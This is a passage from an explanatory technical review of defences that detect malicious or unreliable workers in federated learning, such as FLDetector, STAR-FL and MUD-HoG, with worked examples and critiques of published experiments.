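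In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), if the global model's error rises by more than a set factor, the server multiplies the reputation of every participant in the preceding round by a penalty below 1. Honest workers lose reputation too, but they regain it in successful rounds, while attackers keep taking part in rounds that damage the model. This works only if participation varies. If the same ten hospitals join every round, they all get the same penalties, so their reputations never diverge.

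### A cheaper way to calculate the gain

Running every local model on the held-out set takes time. With 10,000 workers and 1,400 items, the server would have to make 14 million predictions per round.

*Zeno++* (2019) replaces these predictions with an approximation. The server calculates the gradient of its own held-out loss once and takes the dot product with each submission. Written for updates, and leaving out the size penalty, the approximate gain is

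$$-\nabla f(GM)\cdot u_j$$

where $u_j$ is worker $j$'s update. Suppose the held-out gradient at the toy global model from the first section is (−1, −0.5), so the loss falls fastest toward (1, 0.5).

| Worker | Update | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.50 |
| D, honest with unusual data | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0 |
| C, malicious, shrunken update | (−0.25, −0.18) | −0.34 |

Gain correctly ranks D above C, at least with this held-out gradient, whereas distance from A made D look worse. Reversing an update reverses the sign of its gain, so a worker that flips the sign of its honest update gets the negative of the honest score. The approximation is reliable only for short updates, because the gradient describes the loss only near the global model.

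*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) adapts this score to federated learning. The server scores the combined update of a cluster of workers and discards it if the score is below a threshold. The score can identify a cluster whose update is harmful, but not which worker in the cluster is responsible.

### Honest workers that lower the score

Honest workers can have negative gains too. In the earlier example with one weight, the best weight was 1 for worker A's data and 3 for worker B's, and the global model settled at 2. If the held-out set represents both workers' data equally, its loss is 0.50 at the global model. A's honest training moves the weight to 1.59, and B's moves it to 2.41. The loss is 0.58 at both points, so both workers have a gain of −0.08 in every round, even though the average of their models is the best possible model.

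Negative gains are expected in federated averaging even from honest workers, because an average of networks can outperform each of them, as it did in McMahan and colleagues' experiment. So a server shouldn't treat every negative gain as an attack, especially once the global model has stopped improving.

The problem is worse when the held-out set lacks a worker's classes. Suppose a worker has only images of 8s and 9s, and the server's set contains only the digits 0 to 7. As the worker trains, its local model gets better at 8s and 9s and worse at some of the other digits, but the server can measure only the decline. If the global model's accuracy on this set is 80% and then 82%, the worker's might be 60% and then 61%. The worker trails the global model by 20 and then 21 points, which looks very bad. But its own accuracy has risen by a point, so attestedFL-3 accepts it.

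The server could compare each worker's gain with its own earlier gains. This would show a drop of only 1 point for the worker with the 8s and 9s, and a rise of 2 points for the honest worker in the damaged federation. But it would show no change for the sign flipper, whose gain was −2 both times. An attacker that has done the same harm since its first round is hard to distinguish from an honest worker whose data differs from the server's.

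An attacker can also target classes missing from the server's held-out data. If that data has no 8s or 9s, mislabeling those digits won't necessarily raise the attacker's held-out error. Pan and colleagues tested attacks aimed at missing classes and found little effect. On the medical data, the final accuracy was about 75% with five classes missing, slightly above the 73.1% they measured without an attack. But their method assumes that all workers' data comes from the same distribution, so the agent only has to put enough weight on honest workers, whose submissions cover the missing classes. attestedFL-3 has to evaluate each worker individually, without held-out examples of those classes.

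Measuring accuracy on each class separately takes many more items than just covering every class. With 87 items spread over ten classes, each class has about nine, and at a 20% error rate the standard error for one class is 13 percentage points. If the server can't get enough real data, it could generate some. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) builds temporary models from the workers' updates and measures their loss on synthetic datasets. The server can generate as many 8s and 9s as it needs this way, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the synthetic data resembles real data.

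### When an attacker knows the held-out set

Al Mallah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the held-out set can train on it and evade attestedFL-3. A neural network can easily memorise 87 items while doing badly on everything else.

Partial knowledge is less useful. Pan and colleagues tested an attacker that knows what kind of data the server uses but not which examples. It submits a gradient proportional to

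$$\nabla_\theta\big(\ell(\theta, D_0) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta, D_1)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $D_0$ is data like the server's and $D_1$ is the attacker's own training data. Following this gradient lowers the loss on $D_0$, to win the agent's trust, and raises it on $D_1$, to damage the model. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance, and they used 10. In a version that also tried to mislead the agent's learning process, accuracy was about 82% on the restaurant reviews, compared with 84.5% without an attack. On the medical data it was about 65%, compared with 73.1%. Pan and colleagues describe both as close to normal, but a loss of 8 points is hardly negligible.

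They also concede that an attacker with the exact examples could win the agent's full trust, though they expect this to be rare. How rare depends on where the examples come from. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the server drew its set from the training data, and every worker had a copy of that data. An attacker would therefore have all the candidate examples, though it wouldn't know which ones the server had picked.

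Xie and colleagues avoid part of this problem by drawing the evaluation examples after the submissions arrive. An attacker then can't tailor its submission to those exact examples, but one that has stolen the whole pool can still train on all of it.

New examples are a problem for attestedFL-3, because the server would be comparing errors measured on different items. In the example with 87 trips, this would raise the standard error from 3.3 points back to 6.1. To avoid the increase, the server has to rerun the worker's previous local model on the new items. Measuring the worker's gain over the global model it received doesn't have this problem, because the server already has that model and the new local model and can test both on the same new items.

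### Trusting the losses that workers report

A server without any held-out data could ask the workers how well they are doing. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, from January 2026, describes a method of this kind called FL-LTD. Each worker sends its average training loss along with its update, and the server calculates the relative change from the previous round:

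$$R_j(t) = \frac{\lvert \ell_j(t) - \ell_j(t-1) \rvert}{\ell_j(t-1) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\ell_j(t)$ is the loss that worker $j$ reports, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a worker if this change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a worker if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, because a worker that isn't training may report almost the same loss each time.

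The server keeps flagged workers in training but gives their updates less weight. When it flags a worker, it sets a counter for that worker to a fixed value and lowers it by one after every round without a new flag. The penalty lasts until the counter reaches 0. With five workers and a penalty factor of 0.1, a flagged worker's share of the average falls from 20% to 2.4%. This keeps an attacker that alternates between good and bad behaviour from regaining its influence right away, and it lets honest workers recover from a false alarm. But FL-LTD doesn't limit the size of updates, so an attacker can offset the penalty by sending an update ten times as large.

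The experiment used MNIST with non-IID data and ran for 20 rounds with five workers, one of them malicious. FL-LTD reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The gap is hard to interpret because, in the attack the paper describes, the malicious worker falsifies its reported loss, which plain averaging ignores. False losses alone couldn't have lowered plain averaging's accuracy, so the worker must also have sent harmful updates, or something else must have differed between the two runs. The paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate that could settle the question.

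A more basic problem is that the attacker chooses the loss value the server checks. Suppose the thresholds are 1% and 50%. An attacker can pass by reporting a loss 10% lower every round, whatever its updates contain. Once its reported loss is close to 0, the low loss protects it from the lower threshold. If someone else damages the global model and an honest worker's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the server flags that worker for a 60% change. It would also flag an honest worker whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.4, because the formula ignores the direction of the change.

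Self-reported losses take almost no bandwidth to send, and each worker measures its loss on its own data, so the server doesn't need examples of every class. They are better suited to finding faults than attacks. If a software error scrambles a hospital's labels, the hospital will report the jump in its loss truthfully, and the server can ask it to check its data.

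## Predicting a worker's next update from its past

An honest worker's update depends on the global model it started from, so it should change when that model does. KeTS and attestedFL's angle test don't account for this, which is why KeTS would have excluded nine honest workers in the ten-worker example. A server that had predicted the change in their updates would have had no reason to exclude them.

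*FLDetector* (2022), a defence by Zhang and colleagues, predicts every worker's update from its past in each round and flags workers whose updates repeatedly fail to match the prediction. It can detect sign flipping, which KeTS can't. But in later tests FLDetector often flagged honest workers, and in some cases it flagged all of them.

### Allowing for the movement of the global model

FLDetector works with gradients. If a worker takes a single training step, its update is its gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate, so predicting one amounts to predicting the other. Between two rounds, the gradient $g_j$ of worker $j$ changes according to

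$$g_j^{t} = g_j^{t-1} + H_j^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, and $H_j^t$ is the worker's Hessian averaged along the straight line from the old global model to the new one. The Hessian is the matrix of rates at which each part of the gradient changes as each weight changes. The equation is a version of the mean value theorem, by which the total change in a quantity equals its average rate of change times the distance travelled. The equation is exact if the worker calculates both gradients on the same examples.

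The server doesn't know $H_j^t$, so it substitutes an estimate $\hat H^t$ and predicts

$$\hat g_j^{\,t} = g_j^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

In the example with ten workers, the model has one weight. Nine workers have data best fit by a weight of 2, and the tenth has data best fit by 12. Between rounds 2 and 3, the global model moved up by 0.725 and the average update fell by 0.297, or 0.41 per unit of movement. The global model moved up by another 0.428 between rounds 3 and 4, so the server predicts that every worker's update will fall by 0.175.

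The table adds two attackers, on the assumption that they don't change the global model's path. One has the same data as the nine workers but flips the sign of its updates. The other sends 0.5 every round without training.

| Worker | Update in round 3 | Prediction for round 4 | Update in round 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| The tenth | 4.11 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 0 |
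| Sign flipper | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Sends 0.5 every time | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The server predicts all ten honest updates exactly, including the nine reversals and the tenth worker's unusually large update. It also detects both attackers, which KeTS would miss, because their updates don't move in the direction the server predicts from the federation as a whole.

This advantage fades as training settles, because the expected change is proportional to the movement of the global model. By round 10, the global model moves by only 0.018 and the sign flipper's error has fallen to 0.015. A little noise in the honest updates would hide an error that small.

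Some attacks are invisible even early on. If the tenth worker were an attacker whose poisoned data favoured 12, its error would still be 0. The same is true of an attacker that adds a constant push $b$ to its honest update in every round, because the push cancels:

$$(u^t + b) - (u^{t-1} + b) = u^t - u^{t-1}$$

The prediction can be wrong only in the round when the push begins. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' running sums can catch this kind of attack, so they are still useful to a server that predicts updates.

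### Estimating the Hessian

A real network has too many weights for the server to store a Hessian. For ResNet-18, the matrix would have about 125 trillion entries and take up 500 TB. Zhang and colleagues use L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that never writes the matrix out. The server records how the global model and the combined gradient changed in recent rounds, and L-BFGS uses this record to calculate how the gradient should respond to the latest movement. If the global model moves in a new direction, the record contains little relevant information, and L-BFGS uses a single typical rate of change for all the weights.

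All the workers share one estimate, so it needs little storage. A record of ten rounds for ResNet-18 takes about 0.9 GB, compared with 450 GB for the previous updates of 10,000 workers. But sharing the estimate means assuming that every honest worker's gradient changes in about the same way when the global model changes.

### From prediction errors to exclusions

In each round, the server measures the Euclidean distance between each worker's predicted and actual gradients and divides it by the sum of all the workers' distances. A worker's suspicion score is the average of this result over a window of rounds. If five workers have distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 in a round, the division leaves them unchanged because they already add up to 1.

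The server then uses the Gap statistic to decide whether anyone is attacking. This statistic measures whether splitting the scores into groups reduces the spread within groups more than it would for evenly scattered random scores. If one group fits best, the server flags nobody. Otherwise, it splits the workers into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each score to the group with the nearest average, and flags the group with the higher average score.

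Dividing by the sum makes scores comparable across rounds, but it also lets one attacker hide another. Suppose a sixth worker with an error of 100 joins the five. The honest workers' scores drop to about 0.001, and the score of the attacker with an error of 0.6 drops to about 0.006, so k-means groups that attacker with the honest workers. The server can detect it only after excluding the sixth worker and running the test again. A group of attackers could therefore delay detection by sacrificing one member at a time.

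Zhang and colleagues prove that an honest worker's expected score is lower than a malicious worker's, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that the workers' data is IID, the server uses plain averaging, the learning rate is small, gradients don't change too abruptly as the weights change, and the attackers flip the sign of their updates in every round. The theorem compares expected scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the two groups' scores are far enough apart for k-means to separate them.

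Their experiments went beyond these assumptions, with three datasets, non-IID data and several attacks, and they reported that FLDetector detected malicious workers accurately. A simplified version that used the previous update as the prediction did worse, which suggests that accounting for changes in the global model helps. One attack was easy to notice, though, because the malicious workers multiplied their updates by 100.

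### What later tests found

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) got very different results in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They were promoting their own method, but one of them, Neil Gong, had also worked on FLDetector, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the difference.

The experiments covered three targeted attacks. In each, 20% of the workers were malicious and attacked in every round. All workers joined every round, and the server used plain averaging. In the scaling attack, malicious workers train on images with a trigger and multiply their updates by a constant. In the edge attack, they train on unusual examples with false labels. In ALIE ("a little is enough"), they use triggers, as in the scaling attack, but calculate their updates by solving an optimisation problem.

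The table converts the published rates into numbers of workers. There were 20 attackers and 80 honest workers, except on ImageNet-Fruits, which had 8 and 32. Sentiment140 contains tweets, and the other datasets contain images.

| Dataset | Scaling: attackers caught / honest workers flagged | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 / 43 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18 / 11 | 0 / 80 | 4 / 45 |
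| MNIST | 19 / 3 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 64 |
| Sentiment140 | 0 / 78 | 0 / 79 | 0 / 72 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 1 / 14 | 0 / 29 | 6 / 9 |

A server that flagged no workers would classify 80% of them correctly. FLDetector did better in only two of the fifteen cases, the scaling attacks on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

Jia and colleagues attribute the failures of training-time defences mainly to non-IID data. On most of the image datasets, half of a worker's images came from one class and the other half from the remaining nine. But the original experiments used the same setting, so it can't explain the change by itself. Non-IID data also seems an incomplete explanation for the Sentiment140 results, which were among the worst even though the workers were probably more alike than in the image experiments, since each held the tweets of about nine randomly chosen users.

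Jia and colleagues also changed the scaling attack, multiplying the malicious updates by 1 instead of the 100 used in the original experiments. With a factor of 1, an attacker trains normally on poisoned data and sends the result, as an edge attacker does. Jia and colleagues state that FLDetector can't detect data poisoning when the workers follow the training procedure, which is consistent with the prediction error of 0 for a poisoned tenth worker.

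ALIE needs another explanation, because its updates don't come straight from training. On three datasets FLDetector separated honest and malicious workers perfectly but flagged the honest ones. The malicious updates must have been easier to predict, probably because ALIE, in its usual form, builds the false update from an average over several malicious workers, which removes much of the noise. *STDLens* treats the steadier group as suspicious. That would have been correct here but wrong against attackers that send random numbers, so prediction errors alone don't show which group is malicious.

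A year later, *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for FLDetector under attack, but many false alarms without one. Minghong Fang worked on both this test and the one by Jia and colleagues. The test used 100 workers for CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10 (a set of colour photographs), 300 for FEMNIST (handwriting from different writers) and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet. Under attack, 30% of the workers were malicious. The server reclassified every worker each round, and the table gives the average share of workers that FLDetector classified correctly.

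| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 52% | 63% | 59% | 68% |
| Trim | 96% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 83% |
| Scaling | 100% | 94% | 90% | 79% | 84% |
| DBA | 89% | 90% | 91% | 79% | 87% |
| Trim and DBA | 87% | 91% | 89% | 70% | 84% |
| Scaling and DBA | 69% | 70% | 88% | 75% | 83% |

Trim is an untargeted attack that writes the false updates directly. In DBA, the distributed backdoor attack, each attacker plants part of a trigger. The last two rows are mixed attacks, in which some malicious workers use one method and the rest use the other. A detector that flagged nobody would score 70% whenever there is an attack, so some of these results are no better than having no detector.

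The top row is more worrying for anyone running an honest federation, because FLDetector wrongly flagged between 32% and 48% of the workers when there were no attackers. The Gap statistic is supposed to prevent this, but honest workers with different data may have different prediction errors, so their scores can form groups even without an attack.

The FLDetector figures from Dou and colleagues need some caution. They were introducing their own defence, SafeFL, and one version of it flags every worker whose loss on synthetic data is above the median. That version flags about half the workers each round, so without an attack it should classify about 50% correctly, but its accuracy in the same table is 92% to 99%. The printed false-alarm and miss rates also fit the accuracies only if the two columns are swapped. The FLDetector figures may still be right, but the evidence from Jia and colleagues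 is stronger, because their error rates fit their accuracies in all but one case.

### One Hessian for everyone or one for each worker

Non-IID data can make the server mispredict an honest worker's update. Suppose an eleventh honest worker's data also favours 2, but its loss is three times as steep as the others'. Its update falls by 0.83 for each unit the global model moves, but the server predicts a fall of 0.41. When the global model moves by 0.428, the server predicts a fall of 0.175 and the update falls by 0.356. The error is 0.18, the same as for the attacker that sends 0.5 every round.

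So unusual data is a problem for FLDetector only if it makes a worker's Hessian differ from the shared estimate. The tenth worker's data is much more unusual than the eleventh's, but its update responds to the global model in the usual way, so its error is 0. In a real network, a worker's Hessian probably does differ if half of the worker's images show one class, because the Hessian depends on the images as well as the weights.

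The obvious fix is to estimate a separate Hessian for each worker from its own history, as a defence described in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) does. The defence also adds up prediction errors over a sliding window and treats the group of workers with the higher average score as malicious. In the one-weight example, it would estimate that the eleventh worker's update falls by 0.83 per unit and so predict the update correctly.

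But the server would learn to predict the attackers' updates just as well. The sign flipper's update rises by 0.41 for each unit of movement, so the server would predict that rise with an error of 0. The error would also be 0 for the worker that always sends 0.5, because the server would learn that its update never changes. With one weight, any attacker whose updates follow a straight line would pass. A server can look for signs of an attack, such as updates that respond in the opposite direction to everyone else's, but this again requires comparing workers with one another.

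Separate estimates also take more storage. Storing ten past gradient changes for each of 10,000 workers takes 4.5 TB, on top of the 450 GB for the latest updates. Separate estimates are also noisier than one averaged over the whole federation, because averaging cancels much of the noise in the individual gradients.

*FedRecover* (2022) keeps a separate record for each worker, despite the storage this requires, to repair the global model after a detector has identified the attackers. By then the model is already damaged, and retraining it from scratch would require the honest workers to repeat all their work. FedRecover restarts training without the attackers and uses the stored records, the mean value theorem and L-BFGS to estimate many of the updates that the honest workers would have sent. Predicting updates from a worker's own past behavior suits this purpose because the server already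 trusts the worker.

*SecureAFL* (2026) is designed for asynchronous federated learning, in which workers send their updates whenever they finish. When one worker's update arrives, the server estimates the other workers' updates from their histories and combines these estimates with the new update. If the new update fails a reliability check, the server uses only the estimates. But the estimates for malicious workers are based on their earlier malicious updates, so even accurate estimates can damage the model.

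### Predicting with a running average

A simpler prediction is that a worker will send roughly what it has sent on average, with recent updates counting most:

$$R_j^t = \beta R_j^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,u_j^t$$

Here $u_j^t$ is the worker's update in round $t$, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the exponential moving average gives to older updates. Computing the average requires no Hessian, and the server stores only one vector per worker. Averaging also reduces noise. The difference between two successive updates is 1.41 times as noisy as one update, but with $\beta = 0.9$ the difference between an update and the average of the earlier ones is only 1.03 times as noisy.

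The disadvantage is that the average lags behind the updates. In the example with ten workers, the nine ordinary workers' updates turn negative in round 4. If the average starts at 0 and $\beta$ is 0.9, it stays positive until round 6, so the cosine similarity between update and average is −1 for three rounds. FLDetector would have predicted all of these updates exactly.

| Basis of the prediction | Storage for 10,000 workers | Allows for the global model's movement | Noise, relative to one update |
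|---|---|---|---|
| Previous update | 450 GB | no | 1.41 |
| Previous update and a shared Hessian | 451 GB | yes, if the workers' Hessians are similar | 1.41 or more |
| Previous update and the worker's own Hessian | about 5 TB | yes | 1.41 or more |
| Running average with β = 0.9 | 450 GB | only after a delay | 1.03 |

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that stores nothing for individual workers. In each round, the server splits the updates into two groups by cosine similarity. It discards the smaller group if the two are different enough, then combines the remaining updates by taking their median. Next, it computes the cosine similarity between this combined update and a running average of past combined updates. If the similarity is 0 or below, the server discards the whole round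 and leaves the global model unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the global model along the running average, with a learning rate proportional to the similarity.

Comparing updates over time can help the server in rounds where most of the participants are malicious. Li and colleagues tested federations in which about 34% of the workers were malicious or faulty. If a server picks ten workers at random from a large population of this kind, the bad workers are in the majority in about 8% of rounds, and the server then discards the good workers instead. If the combined update suddenly reverses direction, the server has another chance to notice the error.

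This approach suits phones because the server doesn't need to know which worker sent which update. A worker can take part once and never return without leaving a gap in the history. But the server never finds out who the attackers are, so they can come back in the next round. Discarding a round also wastes the honest workers' effort.

### STAR-FL and attackers that take rounds off

*STAR-FL* keeps a running average of each worker's updates. The server calculates the cosine similarity between a worker's new update and its average, then uses kernel density estimation, as KeTS does, to look for groups among the cosines. Honest workers should form a dense group with high cosines. The server treats the smaller group as malicious, on the grounds that attackers are usually a minority.

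This test is well suited to catching attackers that poison their data only every third round, because they keep switching between two kinds of update. An attacker that poisons its data in every round is consistent and should be harder to catch. But the smaller-group rule can go wrong in the rounds between attacks, because any small group that appears then consists of workers that are training honestly at the time. The cosine plots cover rounds 15, 30, 45 and 90, which may all be attack rounds, so they don't show how often this happens.

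Random selection also affects the rule. In the experiments, the server picked 10 of 20 workers each round. If six of the 20 are attackers, attackers outnumber honest workers among the 10 picked in only 0.5% of rounds, but equal them in 6.5%. With a larger share of attackers, the smaller group would often be the honest one.

The server also compares the workers with one another. It splits their final-layer updates into two clusters and flags the one whose members are more alike, because attackers share a goal. In the method's description, the server removes updates that both tests flag, but in the pseudocode it removes any worker that either test flags. If each test wrongly flagged 10% of honest workers independently, the server would remove 1% of them under the description and 19% under the pseudocode.

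The formula for the average has a problem too, which it shares with the method of Li and colleagues. As printed, the average already includes the update that the server is about to test. A worker that sends new random numbers every round then gets a typical cosine of

$$\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$$

or 0.44 for $\beta = 0.9$, when it should get about 0. Long updates are worse. If the average has length 1 and an attacker sends an update ten times as long in the opposite direction, the new average is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. It now points the same way as the attack, and the cosine is 1. Anyone implementing the test should calculate the cosine first and update the average afterwards.

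STAR-FL was very effective against the attacks when 30% of the workers were malicious. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

| Dataset | Plain averaging: accuracy / attack success | STAR-FL: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% / 100% | 90.0% / 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% / 77.5% | 72.6% / 4.1% |
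| CIFAR-100 | 59.3% / 52.0% | 53.6% / 7.0% |

The defence reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the data was non-IID, and the attackers poisoned their data in every round and enlarged their updates.

It is much less clear that STAR-FL's results are due to the running averages, because it also has a part that looks at each weight separately. If the workers' updates don't agree clearly enough on whether to raise or lower a weight, the server moves that weight in the opposite direction to their average. The following attack success rates come from tests in which only 10% of the workers were malicious.

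| Parts in use | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between workers | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Running averages | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Both of these | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Sign rule for each weight | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| All three | 2.3% | 3.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the sign rule, which uses no history, did better alone than the complete method. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded most often against the running averages alone. There is no figure for an undefended model with 10% malicious workers. Two attackers, each taking part in half the rounds and poisoning a third of those, contribute only about 3% of all updates, so the attack might have been weak even without a defense.

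Non-IID data weakened STAR-FL as well. With a Dirichlet setting of 0.5 and 30% of the workers malicious, attack success rose to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 79.2% and 42.7%. The results don't include the number of honest workers the server excluded or a comparison with FLDetector, so it's unclear whether a running average produces fewer false alarms than a Hessian.

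## Telling attackers from honest workers with poor or unusual data

Suppose one hospital in a federation has an old scanner that produces blurred images, and it is the only hospital that treats a certain rare disease. Its updates vary more from round to round than the other hospitals' updates, and its local model improves more slowly. If the server excludes the hospital because of this pattern, it loses every example of the disease, so the global model never learns to recognise it.

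All the history tests discussed so far can mistake honest workers with poor or unusual data for attackers. Gupta and colleagues object to attestedFL because it removes workers that stop making progress without checking whether they are honest. They call honest workers with some low-quality data "unreliable", and designed MUD-HoG to keep these workers while excluding attackers. Peer comparison can also exclude honest workers with rare data, and *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that this particularly affects minority groups.

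Excluding an honest worker can also be the right choice. Konstantin and colleagues tested ASMR on tissue images with simulated blood cells and grease spots, severe enough to affect the global model's performance by 50% to 60%. ASMR excludes workers with such images along with the attackers. That makes sense if other workers have clean images of the same tissue, but not if the damaged images are the only ones.

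### A short history and a long one

MUD-HoG computes two summaries of each worker's past updates before round $\tau$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=\tau-l}^{\tau-1} u_j^t \qquad\qquad h_j = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} u_j^t$$

The short history $s_j$ is the mean of worker $j$'s last $l$ updates, and the long history $h_j$ is the sum of all of them. Gupta and colleagues set $l$ to 3. (They reverse the sign of every update, which makes no difference to the comparisons.)

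The short history is better for finding noise. Averaging three updates only reduces independent noise to 58% of its original size, so a worker that adds a lot of noise still stands out. Over 36 rounds, noise shrinks to 17% relative to the constant part of the updates, so the long history would mostly hide it. The short history also shows a sign reversal within a few rounds and causes fewer false alarms than a single update would.

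The long history is better for detecting a persistent aim, such as making the model read 1s as 7s, because a steady push in a worker's updates accumulates faster than noise.

### Identifying one type of worker at a time

In each round, the server looks for sign flippers, then for attackers that add noise, then for targeted attackers, and finally for unreliable workers. It removes each type of attacker before looking for the next.

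| Looking for | History | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flippers | short | Cosine similarity to the median short history is below 0 |
| Attackers that add noise | short | Euclidean distance from the median of the main group is above the largest gap |
| Targeted attackers | long | Worker is in the smaller of two k-means groups |
| Unreliable workers | short | Cosine similarity to the median of the remaining workers is below the largest gap |

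Noise is the hardest case, because workers with blurred images and attackers that add noise both have unusual short histories. The server first separates both types from the main group using DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups nearby points. It then sorts their distances from the main group's median and sets a threshold at the middle of the largest gap. If the distances are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.1, the threshold is 2.1 and the server labels the last two workers as attackers. Gupta and colleagues expect deliberate noise to put a worker farther from the median than poor data does. This is plausible for heavy noise but may not hold if an attacker adds less.

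The server makes a firm decision about a malicious worker only after detecting it in two consecutive rounds. With a three-round history, the earliest detection in the experiments came in round 4.

The paper's "cosine distance" is really cosine similarity. Many software libraries define cosine distance as 1 minus the similarity, which is never negative, so the test for sign flippers would never flag anyone using that definition.

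A more serious problem is that two of the tests always flag some workers, even if none are malicious. K-means set to two clusters always divides the workers into two groups, and a sorted list of different values always has a largest gap. In a federation without targeted attackers, the smaller k-means group could consist of the workers with the most unusual data, and MUD-HoG would exclude them.

### Giving unreliable workers less weight

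Once the server has removed the attackers, it combines the remaining updates like this:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{normal}} \frac{n_j}{n}\,u_j \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j \in \text{unreliable}} \frac{n_j}{n}\,u_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples worker $j$ has, $n$ is the total for all workers, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so an unreliable worker has half the influence of a normal worker with the same amount of data.

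As printed, the weights don't add up to 1. In the experiment with the most attackers, 17 of 40 workers were normal and 4 were unreliable. If all 40 workers have the same amount of data, the weights add up to (17 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 40 = 0.475, so the global model moves less than half as far as it would with a proper weighted average. Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this.

Reducing the weight of the hospital with the rare-disease images is a compromise. The global model can still learn from those images, but more slowly, and no other hospital makes up for the lost influence.

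*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible version of this idea. The server keeps a reputation score for each worker. It fully includes workers it classifies as trusted, partially includes suspicious ones and excludes untrusted ones. A worker can regain its reputation, which would help a hospital that replaces its scanner.

### MUD-HoG with a mixture of attackers

Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 40 workers and 40 training rounds. They used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 to make the data non-IID. To simulate a cheap phone, they blurred half of each unreliable worker's images and had the worker train on only 30% of its data.

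Every test mixed sign flippers, attackers that added noise, and label flippers. In one series of tests, the label flippers relabelled one class, such as 1s as 7s, and in the other they relabelled three classes as a fourth. In both series, the share of malicious workers rose from 12.5% to 47.5% in six steps, and up to 10% of workers were unreliable.

The baselines were plain averaging, the median, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several submissions instead of keeping one), FoolsGold and GeoMed (which uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all submissions). MUD-HoG had the highest accuracy in every test. The table shows how much accuracy MUD-HoG and GeoMed lost as the number of attackers grew, and MUD-HoG's largest lead over the second-best method, in percentage points.

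| Dataset and classes relabelled | Loss, MUD-HoG | Loss, GeoMed | Largest lead over the second-best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one | 0.50 | 9.33 | 1.28 (Multi-Krum) |
| MNIST, three | 0.56 | 12.39 | 1.12 (Multi-Krum) |
| Fashion-MNIST, one | 0.72 | 10.52 | 0.65 (median) |
| Fashion-MNIST, three | 1.50 | 13.21 | 1.47 (median) |

MUD-HoG and the best methods without its long histories all lost little accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide a targeted attack, so Gupta and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the classes involved. Precision here is the share of images classified as 7s that are 7s, and recall is the share of real 2s that the model recognises. MUD-HoG did best on both measures when 42.5% of the workers were malicious. Under plain averaging, the Fashion-MNIST model classified nearly all the images of trousers (940) as sneakers.

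These figures describe the global model. Gupta and colleagues measure the detector separately, by the share of worker-rounds in which it correctly identified attackers or unreliable workers. They give 90% as the maximum, because the detector can't identify anyone in the first few rounds. With 27.5% of the workers malicious, the score for every type of attacker or unreliable worker was between 85% and 90%. The lower scores match the later first detections, so MUD-HoG apparently identified all of these workers in every round after it first detected their type.

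The paper gives no false-alarm rate for normal workers, and every test included all the types of worker MUD-HoG is designed to detect. The results therefore don't show whom it would exclude if every worker were honest. They also don't show that giving unreliable workers half weight is a good choice, because the experiments used only $\alpha = 0.5$ and no class of data was held only by unreliable workers.

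The highest shares tested were 47.5% malicious and 10% unreliable workers, and the 47.5% figure depends on the mix of attacks. Of the 19 attackers, 6 added noise, 5 flipped signs and 8 flipped labels. Once the server had removed the 11 that added noise or flipped signs, only 8 of the remaining 29 workers were malicious, so k-means had a clear honest majority. If all 19 had flipped labels, k-means would have had to separate them from 21 honest workers. Putting two honest workers in the wrong group would then have made the honest group the smaller one, and the server would have excluded it.

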